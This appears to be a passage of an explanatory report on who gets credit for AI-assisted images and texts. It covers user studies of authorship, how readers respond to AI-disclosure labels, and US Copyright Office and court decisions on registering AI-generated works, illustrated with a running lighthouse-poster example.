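Different measures rank the lighthouse posters differently, so researchers have also asked people to judge for themselves. Some had creators edit pictures with AI and then say which parts they considered theirs. Others showed readers a text with a label about AI use and asked what they thought of it. Creators tend to judge by who made which decision, but readers can't see those decisions, and many assume that anything with an AI label had no human input.

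### Roop and its heat map

Sahni and colleagues built Roop, an experimental image editor, after interviewing artists and designers. A user uploads a picture and chooses a mood for it. A language model, GPT-4o, then proposes regions to change, such as the sky or the water, and offers two or three edits for each. The user can preview an edit, accept or reject it, ask for similar ones, or redirect the suggestions in a chat. The user can also ignore the suggestions, paint over an area and type what should change there. An image model makes the edits in both cases.

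Roop logs these exchanges by region. It then gives each region *i* a score for the amount of back-and-forth:

```
c_i = T_i + V_i + M_i + R_i + A_i

T   messages the user typed in the chat
V   suggested edits she previewed on the picture
M   requests for more suggestions like one she had seen
R   1 if she rejected a suggestion, otherwise 0
A   1 if she applied a suggestion, otherwise 0
```

The five terms count equally because the researchers had no evidence for other weights. The software then ranks the *n* regions in the session, starting from 0 for the lowest score, and uses the rank to colour a heat map from blue (least activity) to red (most):

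```
t_i = rank(c_i) / (n - 1)
```

Suppose the lighthouse designer's sea scored 2, her door 3 and her sky 10. Their positions on the colour scale would be 0, 0.5 and 1, so the door would appear halfway between the sea and the sky, although its score is only one point higher than the sea's. Brush edits always get the maximum, because the user chose the area and wrote the instruction.

Sahni and colleagues used the map to find out where creators would disagree with a log of their own work, and didn't present it as a measure of creative contribution.

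Twenty people at a large software company took part, half of whom had less than two years' experience of image editing. Each participant edited two pictures, spending about 15 minutes on each. They edited one with Roop's suggestions and the other with a simpler version that made no suggestions, so they had to choose every region and describe every change. The order varied between participants. After each task, they rated on a seven-point scale who had made the creative decisions, where 1 meant that AI had made them all.

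Fourteen of the 20 participants rated their own contribution lower when AI suggested the edits, four rated it higher, and two gave the same rating. The median rating was 5 without suggestions and 4 with them. A test comparing each person's two ratings gave p = .046, just under the usual threshold of .05. The pictures and moods also differed between the tasks, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference.

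One participant who worked with the suggestions said "my job is to approve or disapprove." Another felt that choosing among proposals and making the last revision was a real contribution. A lower rating of one's own contribution didn't necessarily mean a worse picture, since one person thought the AI-suggested image was better but felt they had contributed more to the other one.

### Two contributors in the same region

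Participants made a picture with Roop's suggestions. Before seeing the heat map, they circled their own decisions on the picture in red, the AI's in blue and shared ones in purple. The researchers then showed them the map and its logs, and asked about any differences from their marks.

Eleven participants separated the decision to make a change from the decisions about how it would look. One asked for zombies without having a specific kind in mind. Another chose to put a lei on a person but left the flowers to the model. A third asked for cement and wreckage in the background and agreed that the map was "very spot on of what I touched," but still considered the result shared because the model had determined what the cement looked like.

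This is the study's main finding. The person's and the model's contributions are in the same pixels, so a more precise map can't separate them. C2PA's regions of interest can't separate them either. For the new sky in version C, a record would need two entries, one for what the designer specified and one for what the model filled in. A saved prompt could help in writing these entries, since details missing from it probably came from the model.

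Roop's rule for brush edits made the mismatch easier to see, and a different rule might have drawn fewer objections. But some participants objected even though they agreed the log of their actions was correct.

Participants also disagreed about whether their effort counted as a contribution. One kept redirecting unsuitable suggestions for a street and felt "I was doing the heavy lifting". Another, whose log would look much the same, repeatedly tried to correct a road, gave up, and credited the road to AI.

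The logs were more useful as a reminder, and six participants reconsidered something after reading them. One had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's work, then saw in the log opinions about those buildings that they had forgotten giving, and wanted to make the mark "more purple". The participant with the road also found a request they had forgotten making, but left the mark unchanged. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) likewise reports that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it, so a log can correct an honest mistake in a creator's account.

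The setting limits how far these results apply. All 20 participants came from one company and edited pictures the researchers supplied, so they may have cared less about credit than an artist would with her own project. The researchers also introduced the map's colours in terms of human and AI creative effort, which encouraged people to read the map as a judgement of who contributed what. The log did not include Roop's last step, which blends the edits by adjusting features such as light and contrast across the picture. Nobody could check whether the intentions participants described existed before they saw the AI's suggestions.

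Sahni and colleagues suggest letting creators attach explanations to selected log entries and keeping those explanations visibly separate from the log. That would preserve the difference between observed and declared claims. They haven't tested whether this approach would help viewers.

### Deciding before the model generates anything

If AI suggestions make people feel they contributed less, a tool could ask for their decisions earlier. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a program that does this, the Proactive Co-Creator. Given a prompt about a cat's party, the program lists its assumptions, such as a patio, and asks questions with several possible answers. The user can correct the assumptions before the model makes a picture.

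Eight of the researchers' colleagues at Google tried it for half an hour. They rated its effects on a scale where 1 meant diminished, 3 meant no change and 5 meant augmented:

| What they rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 |
| Control over the process | 3.89 |
| Feeling that the work was theirs | 3.22 |
| Willingness to claim public credit | 2.75 |

Participants felt more in charge but were, on average, no more willing to put their names to the result. One participant, who had picked from options at every step, didn't know by the end whether the result was what they had originally wanted. The study had eight participants and no comparison group, so the averages are only suggestive. Still, the difference between feeling in charge and claiming the work matters for provenance, because a record could show that someone had a great deal of control over a work they hesitate to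 call their own.

### ArtSplit's percentages

Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, went further and gave artists an explicit split. ArtSplit is a mock-up of a program that watches an artist work with an image generator and then divides the ownership between them. The researchers set the percentages themselves to provoke a reaction, and showed the program only in short videos:

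| What the artist did | Artist's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a prompt and refined the result | 45% (prompt 30, refinement 15) | 55% (brainstorming 20, sketch 15, iteration 20) |
| Wrote a prompt and supplied reference images | 55% (prompt 30, images 25) | 45% (data processing 20, sketch 25) |
| Did all three, before the refinement | 35% (prompt 20, images 15) | 65% (data processing 30, sketch 35) |
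| Did all three, after the refinement | 55% (prompt 25, images 12, refinement 18) | 45% (data processing 20, sketch 25) |

The figures are inconsistent. An artist who supplied a prompt and images got 55% in one video and 35% in another. Refining the picture raised the prompt's share from 20% to 25%. The artist who supplied a prompt and images and also refined the picture got the same 55% as the one who refined nothing, which the participants who made online content considered unfair.

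The researchers interviewed three academic artists with at least 22 years' experience and two content creators about the videos. The content creators mostly accepted the idea of a percentage and argued about its size. One said an artist whose own work went into the model should get at least 70%. The other decided that the numbers could be fair because they described contribution rather than ownership.

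The academic artists questioned whether anyone could calculate a fair split. One compared image generation to rolling a die, because the wanted picture may come on the first attempt or after many. Extra attempts may therefore reflect only bad luck. Another asked what could justify crediting a prompt with 20% of the work instead of 30%. The third doubted that authorship can be divided into separate steps, and worried that artists would gradually limit themselves to actions the software could count.

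Most of the five thought whoever supplied the concept owned the work. The third academic artist objected that a factory owner could use the same argument against the workers. But all five agreed that if they already had the picture they wanted, they wouldn't keep working on it to raise their percentage. The same would apply to the designer of version A if her one sentence happened to produce exactly the lighthouse she had imagined.

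The five interviews show how persuasive a number can be, though they are too few to show what artists in general believe. The content creators had never considered whether creative contribution could be measured, and Jovanovska and colleagues worried that the mock-up had convinced them it could. Buyers who saw "55% human" on a poster might draw the same conclusion.

### Credit for an AI partner and a human one

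In their survey of credit, He and colleagues compared many kinds of help. About half of the respondents imagined writing a work document with a colleague, and the rest imagined writing it with an AI system. For each kind of help, they chose one of seven levels of credit, from sole authorship for themselves (−3) through equal authorship (0) to sole authorship for the partner (+3). These are some of the averages, with the level of credit each represents for the partner:

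| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74, none | −2.15, acknowledgement |
| Revised tone and style | −1.83, acknowledgement | −1.45, secondary author |
| Added new ideas | −1.03, secondary author | −0.79, secondary author |
| Turned notes and ideas into finished prose | −0.04, equal author | 0.17, equal author |
| Wrote about half of the text | −0.67, secondary author | −0.16, equal author |
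| Wrote the whole text | 2.05, primary author | 2.70, sole author |

The type of contribution mattered most to respondents, and over 90% of them called it important. The amount mattered too, but respondents generally gave an AI partner less credit than a colleague for contributing the same amount. Even when AI wrote everything, respondents on average kept some credit for themselves. One explained that the AI wouldn't have written the article without their drive.

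The row about notes is the closest to version B, where the designer supplied a sketch and a model turned it into a finished picture. On average, respondents split the credit equally, but their answers varied widely, and people may not judge a drawing the way they judge notes.

Respondents were more likely to call initiative important when their partner was an AI (82%) than when it was a human (62%). An AI that wrote a complete text without being asked received an average rating of 2.48, compared with 1.85 for one that did so on request. For recommendations, it made no significant difference whether anyone had asked. He and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a tool, so the person who starts it deserves more of the credit. Roop's results are consistent with this. A program could easily log whether its user requested a suggestion.

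The survey probably favoured the respondents, since every question treated "you" as the writer. Nearly a third of them also developed, designed or studied generative AI in their jobs.

### Two writing studies from 2024

Both surveys of credit and tools like Roop build on two earlier studies of writing. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler and colleagues studied people who wrote postcards to a friend with help from AI or from another person. According to He and colleagues, participants didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-written text, but they were less likely to declare an AI's help than a person's. Even so, 43.3% of participants in one experiment and 61.5% in the other thought disclosure should be mandatory. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

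The study suggests that a signature is poor evidence of what someone privately thinks she contributed, since she may sign a work as its author even though it doesn't feel like hers. More recently, *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) reports that programmers' sense of ownership and their willingness to disclose AI use both depend on how autonomously the system works.

HaLLMark, a tool by Hoque and colleagues, records a writer's exchanges with a language model and displays them in connection with the text. According to Sahni and colleagues, the HaLLMark study showed that such a record can make writers more aware of their AI use and help them reflect on it. DraftMarks, a later system, also uses traces of the writing process to make AI's part in a text more visible. CoTrace instead uses the conversation to track who shaped the goals.

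Roop applied the idea to regions of a picture. It also changed the order of the questions so that participants gave their own judgment before they saw the record. This let the researchers distinguish people who had remembered something from those who had changed their minds.

### What readers think "AI-generated" means

Readers have much less information than creators do. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines and rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half.

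Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, whether the headline was true or false, and even when a person had written it. Labeling a headline as "false" lowered its ratings by 9.33 points, so participants didn't treat "AI-generated" as meaning "untrue".

The second experiment tested why the label had this effect. Some participants saw it without an explanation, while others first read one of three definitions:

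| What the definition said | Effect of the label on a six-point scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no definition) | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

The unexplained label had almost the same effect as the label defined to mean that AI did everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. When asked directly what the label meant, participants agreed most strongly with "AI wrote the whole article".

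The first-draft definition is encouraging for version B because it describes a person who directs the work and a model that produces most of the material. With this definition, the penalty was no longer detectable. The result is less certain for American readers, whose ratings under this definition didn't differ significantly from their ratings under the unexplained label. All the effects were small. Participants also had to answer a question about the definition before they began, so they gave it far more attention than most people give a label in a social media feed.

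A label's wording can cause other misunderstandings. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, cites research in which people correctly connected "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

### Labels with degrees

A graded label tries to put the explanation into the label itself. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how source labels affect people's judgment of faulty arguments, participants compared comments with different stated sources. They preferred them in this order:

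1. Human
2. Human + AI
3. AI + Human
4. AI
5. No disclosure

The labels "Human + AI" and "AI + Human" name the same two contributors, but participants read the order as a ranking. They understood "AI + Human" to mean, for example, that AI had written the comment and a person had given feedback. So people can notice a difference in control from very little text. They may also read in more than the labeller intended, since "Human + AI" doesn't specify who did what.

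In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as a speech, a diary entry or a letter to a friend, and to rate the author. They then told each reader that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the supposed AI sentences and asked for new ratings. AI had actually written all the texts, with light corrections by a person, so the disclosed share was unrelated to the quality of the writing.

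Ratings for trustworthiness, goodwill, competence and likability fell further as the stated AI share rose. Readers' comments divided roughly at 50%. Of the 183 comments that described the AI use as appropriate or merely assistive, 125 were about texts with a stated share below 50%. Of the 103 that complained about a lack of human effort, 77 were about texts at 50% or above. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use.

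The purpose of a text could matter more to readers than the percentage attributed to AI. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology because AI had supposedly produced 10% of it. Personal letters did worst on trust, goodwill and likability, while readers were more forgiving of persuasive and imaginative writing.

A graded label can therefore protect someone who used AI lightly from the assumption that it did everything. But these percentages describe the AI's share of the sentences, and readers treated them as a guide to the author's effort. A model rendered nearly all of version B, so a similar label on the poster might say "95% AI" and hide the sketch and the forty prompts more than a vague label would. Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025) addressed authorship more directly in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, which asked 602 people about different degrees of AI help with writing. Greater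 AI involvement made people less likely to see the human as the sole author, according to the summary by Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) in *More Human or More AI?*.

### Showing readers the process

Kusters and colleagues tested whether readers could understand a fuller account. They took two BBC articles and made two versions of each. For the mostly human version, they gave ChatGPT the original article and asked for a headline and small changes of style. For the mostly AI version, they gave it only the headline and asked for an article. They then described how each version was made in four ways:

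- a short text about what the journalist and the AI had done
- a "role-based" timeline with icons of a person and a robot
- a "task-based" timeline with five stages of production, a sparkle symbol for AI and more detail when the reader pointed at a stage
- a chatbot with a menu of questions.

Thirty-two readers each saw every combination. Most could tell the mostly human articles from the mostly AI ones, but the design affected their answers. For the mostly human articles, the timeline with the robot made readers see more AI involvement than any other design. The odds of an answer nearer the AI end of the scale were about 3.5 to 5 times as high, though the study was too small to estimate this precisely. That timeline also made readers think AI had done more of the fact-checking. For the mostly AI articles, the timeline of tasks made readers see more human involvement than the text or the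 chatbot did.

A possible reason is that a timeline gives every step a similar amount of space, so a robot icon for "wrote the headline" looks as important as a person icon for "wrote the article". A display of the designer's C2PA actions could have the same problem, because one click on a sky button and an afternoon of retouching would each take up one line.

The chatbot gave the most detailed information but took readers the longest, averaging 150 seconds per article, including the questionnaire, compared with 110 to 116 for the other designs. These readers had been asked to study the disclosures, whereas someone scrolling past the lighthouse poster wouldn't spend two minutes on its history.

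Detailed records may be more useful to people who have a reason to check them. *CreditMap* proposes a ledger of contributions to scientific papers. In a test with 250 questions about who had done what, 94% could be answered correctly from the full ledger and none from a yes-or-no disclosure of AI use. The ledger also raised ratings of fairness and, to a smaller extent, trust. But those ratings came from AI models playing reviewers, so they are weak evidence of how human reviewers would react.

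### Correcting misreadings and losing trust

A more detailed label can help a creator when it replaces a bare "AI-generated" label, because a good explanation can remove the false assumption that nobody directed the work, as Altay and Gilardi found. But where there would otherwise be no label, any disclosure can reduce trust. LeeYouk reviews 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed AI use, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

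More detail doesn't reliably solve this. Another experiment in LeeYouk's review used long disclosures on news articles, covering AI use, human oversight and accountability. Readers said they preferred the detail, and it made them check sources more often, but it also lowered their trust and their interest in subscribing. The reason for using AI may matter more than the amount of information. In research by Li and Lu, people responded better to a generated news image if the publisher had used it to protect someone's privacy than to save money, though they still trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph.

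Some of that lost trust was misplaced. A reader who admired a letter for its sincerity has reason to reconsider after learning that a model wrote most of it. Checking sources more often is also a sensible response to news. The loss is harder to justify when a journalist wrote and checked every sentence and AI only tidied the style. The experiments suggest that an explanation works best in this case.

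For pictures, the person who discloses nothing has an extra advantage. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the art they like to human artists, whatever its real source. Participants most often reported looking for technical mistakes, but this didn't make them less prone to the error. The paper also cites research showing that people give lower ratings when they learn, after forming a first impression, that AI made the work. If the designer of version B explains her process and the designer of version A says nothing, viewers who like both posters may give the designer of version A more credit.

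AI labels can lower people's ratings of content without changing what they believe after reading it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read arguments about US policies that were labeled as coming from an expert AI model, labeled as coming from a human expert, or not labeled. The AI label didn't make the arguments less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had few other effects.

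Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled pictures. LeeYouk describes an experiment in which AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images, as intended. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. A reader who sees an AI label on version C might doubt that last night's storm happened, and then believe a false claim illustrated with an unlabelled photograph of a different storm.

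## How much human direction does US copyright require?

US copyright law protects only what a person authored, so the designer of version B can't claim the whole poster just because she came up with the concept or spent a week on it. The US Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, applies the law this way to AI-generated pictures. No court has yet decided how much direction makes someone the author of a model's output.

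### Authors, ideas and expression

The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship" in a fixed form, such as a canvas or a computer file. A work is original if the author created it independently and with at least some creativity. The author must also be human. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief defending one of its refusals to register a work, cites appeals court decisions that rejected a monkey's copyright claim and denied copyright in a wildflower garden.

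Copyright covers expression, the particular form a work takes, but not the idea behind it. Anyone may use the idea of a poster showing a lighthouse at dusk under an empty sky, but a designer's drawing of that scene, with its particular tower and line of cliffs, is expression. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court described an author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

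Prompting resembles instructing another person, and courts have ruled for decades on whether giving such instructions makes someone an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and later approved the finished drawings. The court held that the builder was not an author of the drawings because he had contributed only ideas.

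But an author doesn't have to do all the physical work. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled a series of maps and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them. The court held that he could be the author because the firm did not change the substance of what he had expressed. It limited this rule to cases where the other party's work amounts to "rote or mechanical transcription".

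An image model does much more than transcribe. Even with the designer's sketch, it has to supply the texture of the stone and the shape of the waves. Her claim to copyright is stronger than the builder's if the model kept her composition, but weaker than the map-maker's.

### What *Thaler v. Perlmutter* decided

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025, in a decision summarised in the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which ties the length of a copyright to the author's life and gives certain rights to the author's widow or children. According to Artificial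 Inventor, the project behind Thaler's case, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 2 March 2026, so it stands. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) explains that the appeals court expressly did not decide how much creative direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool, because Thaler's application claimed no human contribution. The lighthouse designer would name herself as the author, so *Thaler* doesn't settle her case.

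### What the Copyright Office has registered and refused

In the meantime, the Copyright Office has had to decide such cases. Its decisions depend more on the kind of work the applicant did than on the amount.

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its pictures with Midjourney, using what Kashtanova described as "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Copyright Office registered the book, then discovered that the application had not mentioned AI. In February 2023, it replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered the text and the selection and arrangement of the pictures with the text. It did not accept Kashtanova as the author of the individual pictures. On the Office's view, someone could reuse a single picture but not copy a whole page. The Office accepted that a person's edits to a picture could also count as authorship.

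Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place at the Colorado State Fair, as Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* recounts. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures. He had the program make variations of one, chose a result, removed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software. The Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he excluded the picture that Midjourney had generated. Allen refused, so he got no registration, although the Office's examiner had written that he "added new creative authorship" to the generated picture.

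Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* entirely from AI-generated material. He began with one generated image and made about 35 edits to it through inpainting. For each edit, he marked an area, described what should go there and chose among the results. The Office first refused to register the picture. Invoke asked it to reconsider, and supplied a time-lapse video of the process and an explanation of Keirsey's choices. In January 2025, the Office registered the picture for the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

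This registration protects the way Keirsey combined the generated pieces, not each piece itself. The video helps explain why his 35 edits succeeded where Allen's 624 prompts had failed. It showed Keirsey deciding what went where in the picture, while Allen described accepting or rejecting whole images. However, the applicant supplied the video, and someone could stage such a recording. A registration is also only an agency's decision, which an opponent can challenge in court.

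Two other applications are closer to the lighthouse posters because they began with a picture a person had made. For *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova drew a picture by hand and gave it to an image model with a prompt. The Office registered the work, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained visible and could be separated from the AI's additions.

The Office refused to register Ankit Sahni's *Suryast* on the ground that an AI tool, not Sahni, had generated its expressive elements. Sahni had photographed a sunset over a building and used the tool to render the photograph in the style of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. He sued in California on 8 May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates describes his facts as potentially stronger than Allen's, because he took the photograph himself and both the photograph and the style he chose are visible in the result.

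The outcomes for *Rose Enigma* and *Suryast* are hard to reconcile by looking only at how the pictures were made. The scope of the claim may matter more. Kashtanova's registration covers only the drawing that shows through in the finished image. For version C, the designer would have a stronger claim to her photograph of the lighthouse than to the whole poster with its new sky.

### Why the Office rejects prompts alone

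In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that existing law was adequate and that each work needs to be assessed individually. It also concluded that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts do not alone provide sufficient control".

The argument starts from the difference between an idea and its expression. A person describes what they want in a prompt, and the model determines how it looks. The Office acknowledged that a very detailed prompt could contain expressive elements. The words of a prompt can have their own copyright if they are creative enough, but that copyright would cover only the text, not the picture the model makes from it.

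The Office's test with the bespectacled cat showed how much the results of a single prompt can vary. The later brief against Allen adds another example, "celadon owl pitcher", a prompt from Midjourney's own documentation. All twelve results showed a green ceramic pitcher shaped like an owl, but the pitcher's form, shade of green and eye colour varied. Another prompt was for a happy white bunny with low ears, but several of the bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

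Variation is an imperfect test of control, because fixing the seed can remove it without giving the user more say in how the picture looks. The details that the prompt leaves out are better evidence. For example, nobody specified a shape for the twelve pitchers, so the model had to supply one.

The Office also did not think that revising a prompt many times solves the problem. It compared this to rolling dice again, which gives a person more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. Some commenters on the report argued that a user becomes the author by accepting a result. The Office rejected that argument and contrasted such users with the painter Jackson Pollock, who could not predict exactly where his paint would land but chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and applied the paint himself.

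The comparison with dice fits someone who repeats the same request and hopes for a better picture, but it fits less well when each new prompt corrects a particular fault and the model changes only that. The Copyright Office limited its conclusion to current technology and left open the possibility that prompts will one day give people enough control.

### What the designer could protect

The 2025 report also describes contributions that copyright can protect in a work containing AI-generated material. Each could apply to part of version B.

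A person who gives the model her own drawing, photograph or text keeps her copyright in whatever part of it remains perceptible in the output. The designer could claim the lines of the tower and cliffs she sketched if they are still visible in the finished poster. She probably could not claim the lighthouse's position because she drew a rough circle showing the model where to put it, since placing a lighthouse on the left is close to a bare idea.

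Changes a person makes to the output afterwards can also be protected if they are creative enough. If the designer repainted the top of the tower, her brushwork could qualify, but removing a speck of dust would not. The Office also accepts that AI tools for editing particular regions can give a person control over the choice and placement of elements, as in *American Cheese*. Provenance records that use IPTC's codes separate AI edits from human edits, even though an AI edit can contribute to a person's copyright claim.

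Copyright can also protect selection and arrangement, as in *Zarya*. Choosing the best of forty lighthouse pictures would not qualify, because the Office treats choosing a single output as approving it, not authoring it. If the designer instead chose twelve of the pictures and arranged them with captions to tell the story of a storm, she would have created the sequence. Her copyright would cover that arrangement, but someone else could still use one of the pictures separately.

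### What an applicant has to disclose

An applicant must disclose AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and exclude it from the claim, which is called a disclaimer. The same rule applies to older material by other people. For example, someone who publishes a new edition of an out-of-copyright novel can register her own introduction and illustrations but has to exclude the novel.

The disclaimer can be short. The Office does not ask applicants to list their tools or state exactly how much of the work each one produced. For version C, the designer could claim the photograph and exclude the AI-generated sky in a few words. She would not have to submit a C2PA manifest or a prompt log.

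Mistakes can still put a registration at risk. Kashtanova lost the original registration for *Zarya* after the Office learned about the AI pictures. In a lawsuit, an opponent can also attack a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information. An accurate registration is useful because a court may presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts in the certificate are correct. The disclaimer limits what that presumption covers.

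The Copyright Office relies heavily on applicants' own accounts of how they made their work. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office found out because his prize had made the national news. The examiner then asked for his prompts, the original Midjourney picture and a description of his edits. An ordinary application may need only a sentence about human contribution, but if the examiner questions the claim, the applicant may need evidence of how they worked.

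According to its brief, the Office had issued thousands of registrations for works created with AI by January 2026. The figure does not show how much people contributed to those works. Many may be books or films in which AI supplied a small part.

### Allen's lawsuit

Allen sued the Copyright Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter, in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. The main dispute is over the picture he accepted from Midjourney, before he edited it. According to Romano Law, he says he spent more than 100 hours refining prompts, choosing among pictures and editing. He argues that this work amounts to authorship.

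Allen mainly compares Midjourney to a camera. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer could be the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a machine had formed the image. Allen argues that Midjourney is likewise a tool for expressing his vision. He also accuses the Office of a double standard for requiring AI users to show precise control when photographers get copyright in pictures that owe something to luck.

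In its reply of 16 January 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office agreed that using a machine doesn't rule out authorship. But it pointed out that the photographer in *Sarony* had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, and arranged the light and shade. Allen described his prompts only in general terms, such as subject, tone, composition, use of colour and style. The Office said that nothing in this description was equivalent to arranging a sitter in front of a camera.

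A photographer's copyright doesn't cover everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), which concerned a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback, the court held that the copyright did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. By the same reasoning, a person who controlled part of an AI-generated picture could hold copyright in only that part.

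The camera comparison is more persuasive for some photographs than for others. A photographer who takes 600 frames and keeps one also relies on chance and selection, but she determines what each frame contains by choosing where to stand and where to point the camera. Allen's prompts narrowed the range of possible pictures but did not fix the position of any figure or light. He might have shown otherwise by disclosing the prompts.

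He declined to reveal his prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works. The Office therefore could not compare his final prompt with the picture. Even if creators have good reasons to keep their prompts private, it is difficult to prove that the prompts controlled particular details without disclosing them.

Allen also argues that an artist can adopt a lucky result, relying on *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The judges remarked that a copyist startled by thunder might make an accidental variation and then claim it as his own. The Office replied that this remark was not part of the court's holding, and that it concerned accidents in a person's own work. The copyist was still moving the tool himself when the thunder startled him. Allen conceded in a filing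 that choosing a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

### Effort and the 624 prompts

In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court rejected effort as a basis for copyright. The Office applies the same rule to Allen's prompts. It compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The artist made the painting, even if the collector worked hard to get the right one.

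The Office also treats the number of prompts as a sign that Allen lacked control, reasoning that he had to keep trying until Midjourney produced something acceptable. This argument is weaker, because a painter may make dozens of studies before a composition works, and a prompt count doesn't distinguish corrections from retries.

A lack of effort shouldn't prevent copyright if effort doesn't earn it. This argument has come up in a California dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, a character from the "Italian brainrot" memes. An Indonesian man made the character in 15 minutes with seven prompts, according to NHPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026). Do Big Studios, the company behind a video game featuring the character, went to court to argue that nobody owns the copyright.

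Steven Stein, a lawyer for the company representing the creator, replied that a drawing he made in 30 seconds could be copyrighted. That is correct, but he would determine every line of the drawing himself. The question for Tung Tung Sahur is whether the seven prompts determined anything comparable, such as the shape of the face, or only supplied the idea of a drum with arms and legs. The case may not settle this, because the creator's side has countersued over trademark, which protects names, logos and other signs of a product's source, and had not tried to register a US copyright.

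### What a ruling might leave open

Both sides have asked the judge in Colorado to decide the case without a trial. Artificial Inventor lists Allen's final reply as filed on 27 February 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The judge appears not to have ruled by early December.

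A decision could be fairly narrow. Allen brought the case under the law on challenges to federal agencies, so the court looks mainly at whether the Office acted lawfully and reasonably on the evidence it had, which did not include the prompts. The judge could therefore uphold the refusal without deciding that prompts can never amount to authorship. The Office says that if Allen wins, the court can only require it to reconsider his application, not to register the picture.

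The technology has also changed since Allen made the picture in 2022. The Office says there is no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that he could only accept or reject each picture as a whole. But it also says he used the variations tool, which produces new pictures similar to the chosen one, so at least one of his choices influenced later pictures.

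In a footnote, the Office says the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025 that let people edit pictures step by step in plain English. The lighthouse designer might now ask the model to move the tower left, then lower the horizon, then remove the gulls. If the model makes each change without altering the rest, she determines more of the arrangement than someone who can only start again. She still wouldn't determine the brickwork unless she described or drew it. The Office's approach to region-by-region editing in *American Cheese* may be a better guide to this kind of editing than its refusal of Allen's picture.

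### Scholars on the Office's approach

According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025), a group of professors asked the Supreme Court to take Thaler's case, arguing that the Office's approach is unworkable, creates legal uncertainty and discourages innovation. They cited Allen's more than 600 prompts as creative control that the Office had ignored. They also said that no US case had granted copyright in AI-generated work despite substantial human contributions. This may be true of court cases, but the Office had already registered *American Cheese*.

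Lea Bishop, a copyright professor, told the Supreme Court that machine authorship is an easy question because only legal persons can own property (Bishop, 2026). She did not support Thaler, but she thinks the Office has misunderstood both the law and the technology, leaving authors and companies unsure what they own and what they may copy. Mark McKenna, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NHPR that he expects an AI drawing, story or song to receive copyright eventually, but cannot predict how many prompts it will take. He thinks even Tung Tung Sahur could have a chance, because the standard for originality is low.

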